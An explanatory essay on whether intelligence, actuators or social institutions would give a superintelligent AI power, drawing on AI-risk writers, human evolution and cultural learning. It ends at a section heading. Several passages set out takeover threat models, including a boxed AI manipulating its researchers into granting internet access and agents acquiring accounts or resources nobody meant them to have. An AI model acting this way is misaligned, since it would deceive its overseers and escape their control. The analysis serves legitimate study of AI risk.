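# Intelligence, actuators and the sources of an AI's power in the world

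## What is the dispute about?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what would give a very capable machine power. A common argument is that humans have weaker muscles and blunter teeth than many of the species they hunt, farm or keep in zoos, so their dominance must come from intelligence, and a machine more intelligent than humans would therefore have power over them. The argument usually concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some critics reply that a program can change nothing unless someone connects it to something that can move objects, make payments or give orders. Others say that power among humans comes mostly from official positions, laws, money and inherited tools, and that an AI would need these too, however intelligent it was.

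The dispute over intelligence and actuators is about whether an AI would have the means to gain power. Whether it would want power is a separate question with its own literature. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI might likewise have the means to take control of something but no inclination to, or the inclination without the means.

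### One model with three sets of actuators

An actuator is any means by which a system changes its surroundings, and a sensor is any means by which it gets information about them. Suppose a company runs a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, in a chat window. The model's only sensor is the text the user types. Its only actuator is the text on the screen, which has no further effect unless the user acts on it. This is a weak actuator, but it still counts as one. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, list computer monitors "and the people looking at them" as interfaces alongside robotic actuators and software tools.

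Now the company connects the same model to a web browser and a bank account, and adds software that runs the model in a loop. The user states an objective, the model drafts a plan, and the software carries out the steps and returns the results to the model as new input. This makes the model an AI agent, meaning one set up to choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that language models are not particularly agentic on their own and become more so through the surrounding system. The model's sensors now include web pages and an account balance. Its actuators include clicks, messages and payments, and a payment can rent a server or hire a courier.

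In the last version the company adds a camera and a robot arm on a laboratory bench. The model can now pick up a test tube without human involvement.

The trained model is the same in all three cases, but its access differs. Access means the tools, accounts, networks, machines and people that a given deployment can reach. Sharkey and colleagues call everything a system could do under any hypothetical access its "absolute capabilities", which stay constant as access grows. Their extreme case is a trained model in storage that nobody has loaded onto a computer, which has all its ability but can do nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, not a fixed attribute of the model.

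Power is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes in the world, including against opposition, so the model with the bank account has more power than the model in the chat window, although the two are equally intelligent. Authority is power that others grant, such as the right to spend money, give orders or approve an action. If the company permits the model to spend 500 dollars, but the software would let it empty the account, its actuators let it do more than its authority permits. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of this gap between what a system is permitted to do and what it can cause. They also note that a model can influence outcomes through a person who holds the relevant decision rights, in which case it needs neither the permission nor the software.

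### Where power comes from: three positions

The boldest case for intelligence is *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Yudkowsky asks the reader to look at early humans as an outside observer would. They had soft fingers, no armour and no venom. They had no steel blades, their bodies could not produce enough heat to melt metal, and DNA was far too small for their fingers to manipulate. An observer who listed their actuators would have concluded that they could never cut stone or rewrite genes. The observer would have been wrong, because humans used the actuators they had to get ones they lacked. Yudkowsky answers common objections in the same way. When people say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that they speak "as if guns had grown on trees".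 When they ask where an AI would get money, he points out that humans had none at first and had to invent it. On this view, a list of the actuators an AI has today is a poor guide to its power, because intelligence can be used to find or build more.

The case for actuators is that an AI cannot affect the world by thinking alone. The same model has no effect as a copy in storage, but can make payments or move test tubes when it is connected to the right systems. Without any connections, making it more intelligent would not change its effect. A system with little intelligence can also do a great deal if it controls the right thing. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system of limited cognitive ability may become highly consequential through wide deployment or a critical operational role. Even theorists who define AI in terms of intelligence accept part of this argument. Legg and Hutter (2007),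 in *Universal Intelligence*, remark that an intelligence which never affected its environment would be "of no practical consequence".

A cruder version, which Sienicki and Sienicki discuss under the heading "AI Has No Body", is easy to answer because a body is only one channel of influence, alongside software, networks, organisations and human operators. The careful version already allows for this, since its actuators include things like bank transfers. Its only claim is that some channel must exist and that the channel's width limits the effects an AI can have through it.

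Other writers think both camps overlook the main source of an AI's power, which is the society around it. When the model pays for a server, the browser sends a short string of text. That text moves money because a bank honours it, courts enforce contracts, and the seller expects other people to accept the money in turn, all of which happens outside the model and the browser. The robot arm, similarly, is the product of generations of engineering that no single mind worked out. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) locates power mainly in the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and propose to split them into capability and power. Their *A guide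 to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

Money appears on both sides of this argument. Yudkowsky cites it as an example of something that intelligence produced from nothing. But he also writes that money exists because people keep believing in it, and that bees will not sell honey for an electronic transfer. This is close to the institutional camp's view that anyone who wants to use money needs the cooperation of everyone else who uses it. Neither side denies that minds invented money or that a payment needs a working bank. They disagree about whether a new and very intelligent agent could obtain such things on its own, how long that would take, and how much it would depend on people handing them over.

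### Two meanings of intelligence

Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit humans, dogs and machines, so they looked for common features in ten definitions from psychologists. In all of them, an individual interacts with an environment. The individual can succeed or fail, which implies a goal, and the emphasis on learning implies that the individual can't fully predict the environment. From these features they drew a definition that AI researchers still quote, in which intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can achieve its goals "in a wide range of environments".

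This definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals is nearly the same as the definition of power as the ability to bring about chosen outcomes. If we accept both, the statement that intelligence gives power is true by definition, and no fact about humans, animals or machines could count for or against it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) bases a forecast on this definition of intelligence. Following Legg and Hutter, it reasons that when two agents of significantly different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. It concludes that an AI whose goals differ from ours will at some point achieve them at our expense.

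Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. In conversation, someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point and added that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Since hardly anyone believes this, he concluded that he had defined power and called it intelligence. The same objection applies even more directly to one of the ten definitions that Legg and Hutter collected, in which the psychologist Robert Sternberg described intelligence as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life".

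Legg and Hutter have a defence, and it lies in their mathematics. They score an agent π by the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that meet certain conditions, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments therefore weigh more than complicated ones. (*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments and rejects this preference for simple ones.) Stalin succeeded in one position in one country. The formula would also test him on number puzzles, unfamiliar games and countless worlds without a Communist Party, and nothing in his career suggests a record score there. So Patel's example tells against the loose phrase "ability to achieve your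 goals" and much less against the formula.

Even on this defence, an agent with the best average over all environments may still lose in a particular one, such as a world where its rival already controls the banks. Legg and Hutter's agents also act by choosing symbols from a fixed list, such as left, right, up and down, and agents under comparison share the same list. In effect they all have the same actuators, so a higher score cannot show that a brilliant program in a chat window would prevail over a dull one that runs a power station. The forecast in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* therefore needs further premises about what each agent can control.

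Other definitions separate intelligence from power. Legg and Hutter cite a statement by 52 experts, who described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. They see no conflict with their own definition, because these abilities allow people to achieve goals. But how much these abilities help in the actual world and against opponents is an empirical question. The AI researcher Pei Wang, in a definition that appears in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), describes intelligence as a capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, having a large bank balance does not make an agent more intelligent.

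Here, intelligence means the ability to predict, reason, plan and solve problems. This is narrower than the ability to achieve goals, so evidence could refute the claim that intelligence is the main source of power. It is also wider than skill at chess or physics. Yudkowsky complains that people hear "intelligence" and think of book learning, and that they talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". He has a point, because working out what another person wants, and which words would persuade them, takes prediction and planning. But the trust that person then gives, and the office they vote someone into, are not part of intelligence.

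Definitions of power can introduce the same circularity. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who says power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Tarsney himself lists cognitive enhancement, along with resources and information, among the ways to increase an agent's power. If intelligence and power are defined separately, the claim that more intelligence brings more power can be tested. The test would require giving the chat window a more intelligent model, changing nothing else, and seeing how much more it could bring about.

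### Power at the start and power acquired later

These arguments often conflate what an AI could do on the day its operators switch it on with what it could come to control over time. Sharkey and colleagues use two terms that fit this distinction. A system's "contextual" capabilities are what it could do right now with its present access. Its "reachable" capabilities also include what it could do with any further access it could eventually obtain. For example, they describe a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator. Their more worrying example is a system whose only connection to the outside world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities would be large even though its contextual ones were small.

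The opposing camps are often answering different questions. "Thought alone moves nothing" is a sound objection about the first day, when the model in the chat window can only produce text. Yudkowsky's argument is about what comes later, since his early humans could at first do almost none of the things he credits to them. A reader who replied to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise argued that thousands of near-identical copies of a capable AI would in time gain more and more direct control over the physical world, if someone gave them the opportunity.

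An AI can also gain access without seeking it. The company in the example might be pleased with the chat window and add the bank account a month later. Sienicki and Sienicki note that operators may expand a system's role and that a deployment may let the system obtain further resources. They conclude that the initial restrictions are incomplete evidence about the limits that will hold later. An agent that persuaded people to give it a bank account would support the case for intelligence, while one that received the account because its owners found this convenient would fit the institutional view better, at least if a less intelligent agent would have received it too.

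Evidence about the first day comes from what deployed systems can reach and what they do with it. This includes tests that give an agent a fixed set of tools, incident reports, the present state of robotics, and older cases in which simple automatic systems already controlled something important. The question about later control needs evidence of how control grows. Relevant evidence includes human evolution, the careers of intelligent people, how intelligent groups have fared, and any case in which an AI agent gained accounts, machines or helpers that nobody had meant it to have. An hour-long test in a closed environment provides a good deal of evidence about the first day but little about later control.

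Any answer about later control also needs a time limit. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent with hardly any intelligence might solve a hard problem in the very long run by trying a vast number of solutions. Similarly, the claim that an AI would eventually gain control could mean that it would take a week or a thousand years. People could see a slow takeover coming and cut the connections, but they might not have time to stop a fast one.

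## Did humans come to dominate other animals because of their intelligence?

The most familiar argument for the power of intelligence compares humans with other species. Gorillas and elephants are much stronger than people, yet people decide how much forest they keep and whether anyone may shoot them. Writers on AI risk put the argument in different ways, but most versions follow these steps:

1. Humans control what happens to other animals far more than other animals control what happens to humans.
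2. Human bodies do not explain this, since many of those animals are stronger, faster or better armed.
3. Human intelligence does explain it.
4. A difference in intelligence would have the same effect between humans and a machine as it has had between humans and other animals.
5. A machine much more intelligent than humans would therefore control what happens to humans.

The fourth step applies the argument about species to machines. Nobody can test this step directly, because superintelligence does not exist, so its credibility depends on the earlier explanation of human dominance. If humans became dominant because of something other than intelligence, a machine that was more intelligent but lacked that other thing might not become dominant.

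Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI attributes human dominance to intelligence. It describes predators and prey in prehistory fighting countless arms races without a winner. When one species grew a shell, another evolved to crack it, and when one became poisonous, another evolved to tolerate the poison. Each species kept to its own niche. Humans then broke this pattern, far too fast for biological evolution to be the cause. An observer who knew only evolution would have expected humans to take at least ten million years to fly between continents. Yudkowsky credits fire, wheat, aeroplanes and the cure for smallpox to the "one trick" of intelligence, so he sees no reason why an AI would need a robot body to do anything of interest.

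The essay argues by elimination, ruling out claws, armour and venom as explanations for human dominance and treating everything that remains as a single power of the mind. But what remains includes several differences between humans and other animals. Humans have unusual hands, they talk, they cooperate with strangers, and they inherit what earlier generations worked out.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls his version of the argument the "gorilla problem". In *Human Compatible*, as quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Press accounts often attribute human dominance simply to brain size. The Taipei Times (2024), for example, reported that humans developed much bigger brains, "leading to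 effective world domination".

Russell (2022) summarizes the reasoning in *If We Succeed*: our intelligence gives us power over the world and other species, we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and we will then have to retain power, forever, over things far more powerful than ourselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of others' objectives and actions. He reports that AI researchers settled on calling a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. These two definitions overlap so much that they raise the same difficulty as Legg and Hutter's.

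In an Aventine interview, *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell says that chimpanzees have much better short-term memories than humans and can remember 20-digit numbers with ease, but that this is nowhere near enough to let them control us. He overstates the evidence about their memory. In the best-known experiment, by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007), a young chimpanzee recalled where up to nine numerals had appeared on a screen, and other researchers later found that people could match him after practice. But Russell's point does not depend on the 20-digit figure. An animal can be good at one mental task without gaining control over anyone, so the argument has to specify which mental abilities made humans dominant.

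In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines intelligence as a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He excludes "achieving objectives", so the claim that intelligence gave humans their power is not circular. He calls the argument from other species "suggestive, but far from airtight" and gives three reasons. First, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Second, human control over other species has limits, and people can reasonably debate whether intelligence is the best explanation for it. Third, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas humans can influence many aspects of how they build AI systems and what they connect them to. He considers this third reason the most important. It would hold even if intelligence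 completely explained human dominance, because it concerns whether the argument extends from species to machines.

Carlsmith still thinks the comparison justifies caution, because the growth of human abilities was a very large event even on the scale of Earth's history.

### What humans dominate

Some biologists and philosophers doubt the premise that humans dominate other animals. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) objects that people measure success by technology and control of the environment, which human intelligence produces, and then conclude that intelligence is the key to success. He proposes measuring success by how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion years. Klotz also considers a large brain wasteful in a stable environment, since the human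 brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest.

This is a good objection to the view that intelligence is evolution's best adaptation. It matters less to an argument about power, because horseshoe crabs have survived for a very long time with little power to choose what happens. Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant and that their intelligence gives them extraordinary means.

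But humans don't dominate all animals equally. They could quickly wipe out the remaining gorillas, but they have fought rats for thousands of years without getting rid of them, and malaria, which mosquitoes carry, still kills around 600,000 people a year. Humans have the most control over large animals that breed slowly and live in places people can reach.

### Hands or minds

The dispute about minds and actuators is more than two thousand years old. In the fifth century BC, the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras held that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. Aristotle reports this view in book IV of *Parts of Animals* and argues the reverse, that humans received hands because they were the most intelligent. Hands are an instrument, he says, and nature, like a sensible person, gives each instrument to someone able to use it. He argues that it is better to give a flute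 to a flute player than to teach flute playing to whoever owns a flute.

Aristotle also answers people who complained that humans are the worst-equipped animals because they are born barefoot, naked and unarmed. He replies that every other animal has a single means of defence and can never take it off, as if it had to sleep in its shoes. A hand can hold a spear, then a sword, then something else, so it can serve as a claw, a hoof or a horn. In Aristotle's account, the unarmed human therefore already has the best actuator in the animal kingdom. Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same observation about human bodies.

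Modern biology rejects Aristotle's reason for putting intelligence first, which was that nature gives instruments to the animals fit to use them. Charles Darwin instead described a process in which intelligence and the body's instruments could each help the other develop. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he calls humans the most dominant animal that has ever appeared on Earth and credits this to their intellectual faculties, social habits and bodily structure. He adds that they could not have reached this position without the use of their hands. He thought it was an advantage for our ancestors to stand on two feet, because hands that had to carry the body's weight or grip branches could hardly have become good at making weapons or throwing stones accurately. Once our ancestors fought with stones and clubs, they would have used their teeth less, and their jaws could shrink.

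### The order of events in the fossil record

Darwin had almost no fossils to check this against. For several decades, many anatomists expected to find that the large brain had evolved first. A skull from Piltdown in England seemed to confirm this in 1912, because it combined a large human braincase with an ape's jaw. When Raymond Dart described a small-brained but apparently upright child from Taung in South Africa in 1925, leading British anatomists dismissed it as an ape. In 1953 researchers showed that Piltdown was a forgery. By then more South African fossils had shown that Dart was right, and later finds have filled in the evolutionary sequence.

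| Years ago | Evidence | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million | *Australopithecus anamensis* walks upright in East Africa | close to a chimpanzee's, about 400 cm³ |
| 3.66 million | Upright walkers leave footprints in volcanic ash at Laetoli, Tanzania | about 450 cm³ in the likely species |
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools, at Lomekwi, Kenya | maker unknown |
| 2.6 million | Sharp stone flakes of a more regular kind in Ethiopia | maker uncertain |
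| 1.8 million | *Homo erectus* lives in Africa and reaches Georgia | roughly 550 to 900 cm³ |
| 300,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* at Jebel Irhoud, Morocco | about 1,300 to 1,400 cm³, as today |

Some of these dates may change. A few older fossils, up to about seven million years old, may also come from upright walkers, and some archaeologists question whether the Lomekwi stones belong to the layer used to date them. But the order is secure. Our ancestors walked upright at least two million years before their brains grew much larger than an ape's, and somebody was breaking stones to get sharp edges before most of that growth.

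This partly favours Anaxagoras over Aristotle, because free hands came before large brains and so can't have resulted from them. But brain volume is a crude measure of what a mind can do, and the toolmakers at Lomekwi needed some intelligence to choose suitable stones and strike them in the right places.

Tools may have made larger brains possible. According to *Genesis of Behaviorally Modern Homo sapiens*, stone tools gave *Homo erectus* more energy and nutrients, and reduced the need for strong jaws, large teeth and a long digestive system. The head and neck could then change in ways that helped with cooling, speech and further brain growth. If this is right, better actuators helped to increase intelligence, which in turn led to better tools, so it makes little sense to credit humans' position to only one of the two.

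### Large brains without hands

Intelligence alone does not seem to be enough for a species to gain even some of the control that humans have. Bottlenose dolphins have brains that weigh roughly 1.6 kilograms, somewhat more than ours. They live in complex societies, and some in Shark Bay, Australia, carry sponges on their snouts to protect themselves while they search the seabed for food. But dolphins have never built anything. They have flippers and a beak, and they live in water, where they could not light a fire even if they had hands.

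Elephants are a harder case for the view that the actuator was what mattered. An elephant's trunk can pull down a branch or pick up a single nut, and an African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. But its cerebral cortex, which does much of the planning and reasoning, has far fewer neurons than ours. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted about 257 billion neurons in one African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. Nearly 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The cortex had 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number.

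Comparisons with humans can't establish that dolphins are intelligent enough to develop technology but lack hands, or that elephants have an adequate substitute for hands in their trunks but lack the intelligence. Neither brain weight nor the number of neurons measures intelligence directly, and it is difficult to design tests that are fair to an animal that lives in the sea. These species also differ from humans in many ways at once, including diet, habitat and the lack of a language like ours, and no practical experiment could isolate the effect of hands. The animals do show that a large brain alone does not lead to technology, which is enough to refute the newspaper version of the gorilla problem.

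Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, as well as hands, stone tools and fire. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* spread into Europe. Researchers disagree about why. Small, scattered populations may have contributed, but neither brain size nor hands can explain why Neanderthals disappeared and *Homo sapiens* survived.

Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys also provide evidence, because they have hands but smaller brains. Chimpanzees have shorter thumbs and a weaker pinch than humans, but they crack nuts with stones and strip twigs to fish for termites. Wild capuchins in Brazil accidentally produce sharp flakes when they smash stones together. Researchers who watched them never saw one use a flake to cut anything, so the monkeys apparently did not understand what the flakes were good for.

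*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the more general problem that human dominance is a sample of one. If intelligence regularly brought power over other species, we would expect to see the same trend among other animals. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live alongside, but the cats kill them fairly often, and chimpanzees do not reshape the forest for their own purposes. The person who began the discussion, who admitted to not being an expert, knew of no general pattern of the most intelligent animal controlling its area. There is a weaker trend among birds, whose intelligence helps them survive but gives them no control over other species. Klotz cites a study by Daniel Sol and colleagues (2007), which found that bird species with larger brains for their size die at lower rates in the wild.

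A participant in the same discussion adds that the more intelligent side can lose even a direct contest. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly commits to going straight, a rational opponent will swerve because that is now the better option, and committing takes less thought than deliberating.

Extra intelligence might only slightly improve an animal's odds of survival until it reaches a threshold, where the animal gains an ability that lets it dominate others. Participants in the discussion suggest several abilities that could mark this threshold, such as making weapons better than animals' natural ones, or building shelters and storing food. The most common suggestion is the ability to pass on knowledge and build on it. A threshold would explain why chimpanzees do not rule over mice. But it would also mean that machines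 need to cross a second threshold, above human intelligence, to gain similar power over us, and nobody knows whether there is one.

### Learning from other people

According to a group of anthropologists and psychologists, cultural learning explains human success better than individual cleverness does. Cultural learning is the passing on of skills and knowledge between people and generations, so that they accumulate beyond what one person could invent. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) makes a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and the abilities of its species. People do not call a pigeon intelligent for finding its way home, since pigeons in general can do that. Some species also have a collective intelligence, in which cooperating members achieve more than any of them could alone, and no species has gone further beyond the limits of the individual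 than humans.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested where the human advantage lies by giving the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. In the tasks about the physical world, subjects had to track a hidden reward, judge which of two amounts was larger, or work out what made a noise. The social tasks included copying a solution an experimenter had just demonstrated and following someone's gaze.

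| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Small children did no better than chimpanzees at problems involving objects, even though the children's brains were already far larger than the apes'. The chimpanzees did clearly better at one task, which required using a stick to reach a reward. The children did better at learning from others and communicating with them. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills that develop early and let them take in the knowledge of their group. These skills would then improve all their other abilities as they grow up.

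One weakness of the comparison is that the experimenters were human, so only the children learned from a member of their own species. The primatologist Christophe Boesch also objected to comparing captive apes with children who live in ordinary families. The most important weakness is that the children were only two and a half. Adult humans reason about objects better than chimpanzees do, and the study doesn't show how much of that lead comes from the brain maturing after that age and how much comes from years of instruction.

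The anthropologist Joseph Henrich looked at cases where educated adults had to live in a place without being taught how. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he describes the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia in 1860 and 1861. On the way back the survivors ran out of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The men ate nardoo, a fern whose spore cases the Yandruwandha made into flour. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but the Yandruwandha's preparation steps made it safe to eat. Burke and Wills skipped those steps, probably without knowing they mattered. They ate large amounts, grew steadily weaker and died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived.

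Sir John Franklin's expedition to find a sea route through the Canadian Arctic had 129 men and two of the best-equipped ships of its time. In 1846 ice trapped the ships near King William Island. All the men died over the following years, in a region where Netsilik Inuit families raised children. The Netsilik knew how to find seals' breathing holes in the ice, build snow houses and sew caribou-skin clothing. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903 with a few men. He learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel, and his crew later sailed the whole route.

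These stories are not controlled experiments. Franklin's men numbered more than a hundred and could hardly have lived by hunting in a place that supported only small bands, however much they knew. They may also have been ill already. Burke treated the Yandruwandha with hostility, so his own judgement was partly to blame. But the men who died had modern human brains and hands and, at the start, better metal tools than anyone who lived there, and they still failed to work out how to survive in the months they had.

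Henrich's example of manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, suggests why intelligence may fail in such cases. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the bitter kind, then separate out the solids and leave them for days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but the remaining poison does its damage over years. A clever person who only boiled the manioc would therefore see no harm and conclude that the other steps were superstition. People who copied their elders would stay healthy without knowing why.

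A group can also lose what it has learned. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many older members of an isolated Inuit community in north-western Greenland. According to Henrich, the survivors no longer knew how to build kayaks or bows, though both would have been useful. The community regained these skills about forty years later, when another Inuit group arrived from Baffin Island, but its intelligence had not changed in that time. Henrich draws a similar lesson from Tasmania, where tools became simpler after the rising sea cut the island off, but some archaeologists dispute his explanation of that case.

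### Modern brains and a long wait

If intelligence alone had brought humans to power, their power should have risen when their intelligence did. David Chapman, a writer with a background in AI research, argues in *Better without AI* that it did not. In a passage quoted in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, he writes that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". He says that technologies that made humans much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and that the much greater gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from any rise in innate intelligence.

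As worded, the claim about chimpanzees is too strong. Scientific American's *The Roots of Human Genius Are Deeper Than Expected* cites evidence that our ancestors had tamed fire by a million years ago and were making stone-tipped spears 500,000 years ago. Chimpanzees have nothing comparable. *Homo erectus* had spread from Africa into much of Asia, while chimpanzees stayed in African forests and woodlands. *Homo sapiens* had crossed the sea to Australia by about 50,000 years ago. Many of the large animals there died out over the following millennia, although researchers still disagree about how far humans were responsible.

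The evidence supports a weaker version of Chapman's point. Longrich, in *When did humans evolve to become fully human?*, dates the modern skull shape to 100,000 years ago or earlier, and infers that people who lived then could in theory have discovered relativity and built space telescopes. Discover's *What Is the Difference Between Early Modern Humans and Ancient Humans?* reports that the record of tools and artefacts begins to look modern only 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, after thousands of generations with little change, and that experts disagree about the cause of the delay. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. *Genesis of Behaviorally Modern Homo sapiens* reports that, before all this, teardrop-shaped Acheulean hand axes had stayed in daily use for more than 1.5 million years with remarkably little improvement.

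Skulls do not record everything about a brain, so intelligence could have increased after the brain reached its present volume. Simon Neubauer and colleagues (2018) measured fossil skulls and found that their inner shape kept changing after that point. It came to match that of living people only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. A change in how brains worked may therefore have contributed to the inventions of that period. But no one has found a change in the brain that would explain how, in the last 10,000 years, humans went from a few million hunter-gatherers to more than eight billion people with satellites and nuclear weapons.

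In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They attribute the difference in power between ancient and modern humans to knowledge, tools and technology, since human biology has changed very little. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they are already "superintelligent" by the standards of people who lived before technology. They conclude that human ability has no fixed biological ceiling for a machine to overtake, because people will use new tools, including AI, to raise their own abilities further.

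### Culture and tools as products of intelligence

The obvious reply is that somebody had to invent the tools. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that humans developed technology through intelligence. It adds that even powerful people who are not brilliant depend on intelligence, because they "hire all the physicists", and concludes that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power.

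The reply is correct about origins, since mice would not have produced a kayak however long they had. Cultural learning is itself a mental ability. A child who copies a demonstration has to work out which movements matter and what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, and Herrmann's social tasks measured abilities of this kind. Carlsmith includes learning, communicating and cooperating in what he calls intelligence for the same reason. Culture was also already present while human brains were evolving. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that early *Homo sapiens* already needed cooking and grinding techniques that each generation taught the next. People who learned these better would have left more children, so culture and intelligence probably drove each other's growth.

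But the reply does not show that intelligence can replace culture. A kayak contains many small discoveries that different people made over a long time, and producing it took their combined intelligence. The Greenlanders who lost their kayaks were as intelligent as their grandparents but went without boats for decades. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

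People can also improve some tools with less understanding than the finished design seems to require. Maxime Derex and colleagues, in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), asked volunteers to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person had five attempts and saw the last two designs of the person before. The wheels became clearly faster over chains of five people, but later participants understood the physics no better than the first ones. The volunteers did need some intelligence to compare results and keep what worked, but a modest amount, applied by one person after another, produced a wheel that might seem to have required much more.

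This reply can also define intelligence too broadly. In stating the usual case for general intelligence, Klotz lists cumulative cultural learning among its components. If "intelligence" covers everything a society has learned over thousands of years, human dominance does come from intelligence, but the word no longer refers to something one brain or computer program could have more of. The argument about machines depends on the narrower sense. In that sense, intelligence was necessary for human dominance, but so were usable hands and a very long accumulation of knowledge. The record contains no example of intelligence producing such dominance without the other two. Explaining differences in power among living people, who have nearly the same brains and hands, requires separate evidence.

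If accumulated knowledge was the main source of human power, a machine that accumulates and shares knowledge faster than people do could have a large advantage even without being much better at reasoning. A language model's training text contains a large part of what humans have written down, possibly including how to prepare nardoo, which Burke did not know at Cooper Creek. Russell expects any general-purpose AI to be able to draw on everything that people know and can do. Participants in the LessWrong discussion add that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, whereas a program can copy itself, with everything it has learned, in seconds or minutes.

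If humans dominate because they accumulate knowledge, an AI's advantage over humans is harder to compare with humans' advantage over chimpanzees. Chimpanzees keep very little of what each generation learns, while humans keep a great deal. One participant argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or does not, so an AI could differ from humans only in speed. Speed could still matter enormously, but it is a difference of degree, since humans and AIs can both build on what they know. Another participant imagines sending the computers and code for a modern language model back to 1950, where the model might not have been able to do very much without the internet to learn from. The model also inherits only the part of culture that people have put into words and images, which leaves out the kayak itself, the seal-hunting grounds and the neighbours willing to share food with a stranger.

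## Are more intelligent people and groups more powerful?

Living people all belong to one species and inherit the knowledge of earlier generations, so comparing them with one another avoids some of the difficulties of comparing humans with gorillas. Critics of the argument for AI risk point out that the most intelligent people don't hold most of the power, as we would expect them to if intelligence were its main source.

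Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this objection in a 2023 tweet. He called equating intelligence with dominance "the main fallacy of the whole debate" about whether AI threatens human survival. Even among humans, he wrote, the smartest do not dominate the others. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are cleverer than they are, but the leaders still make the decisions, and most of the staff do not want to take over. LeCun expects people to design AI systems to behave like such staff.

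Part of this concerns motives. LeCun says the drive to dominate evolved in species with a social hierarchy, such as chimpanzees and wolves, and that orangutans lack it although they are "pretty darn smart". The example of the clever assistant is weaker evidence about the ability to take power than it looks, because some assistants do take over. In 1922 Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party, a job his colleagues considered administrative. It let him choose who filled posts throughout the party, and within a few years his appointees outvoted his better-known rivals.

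### Hawking's cat and the emus

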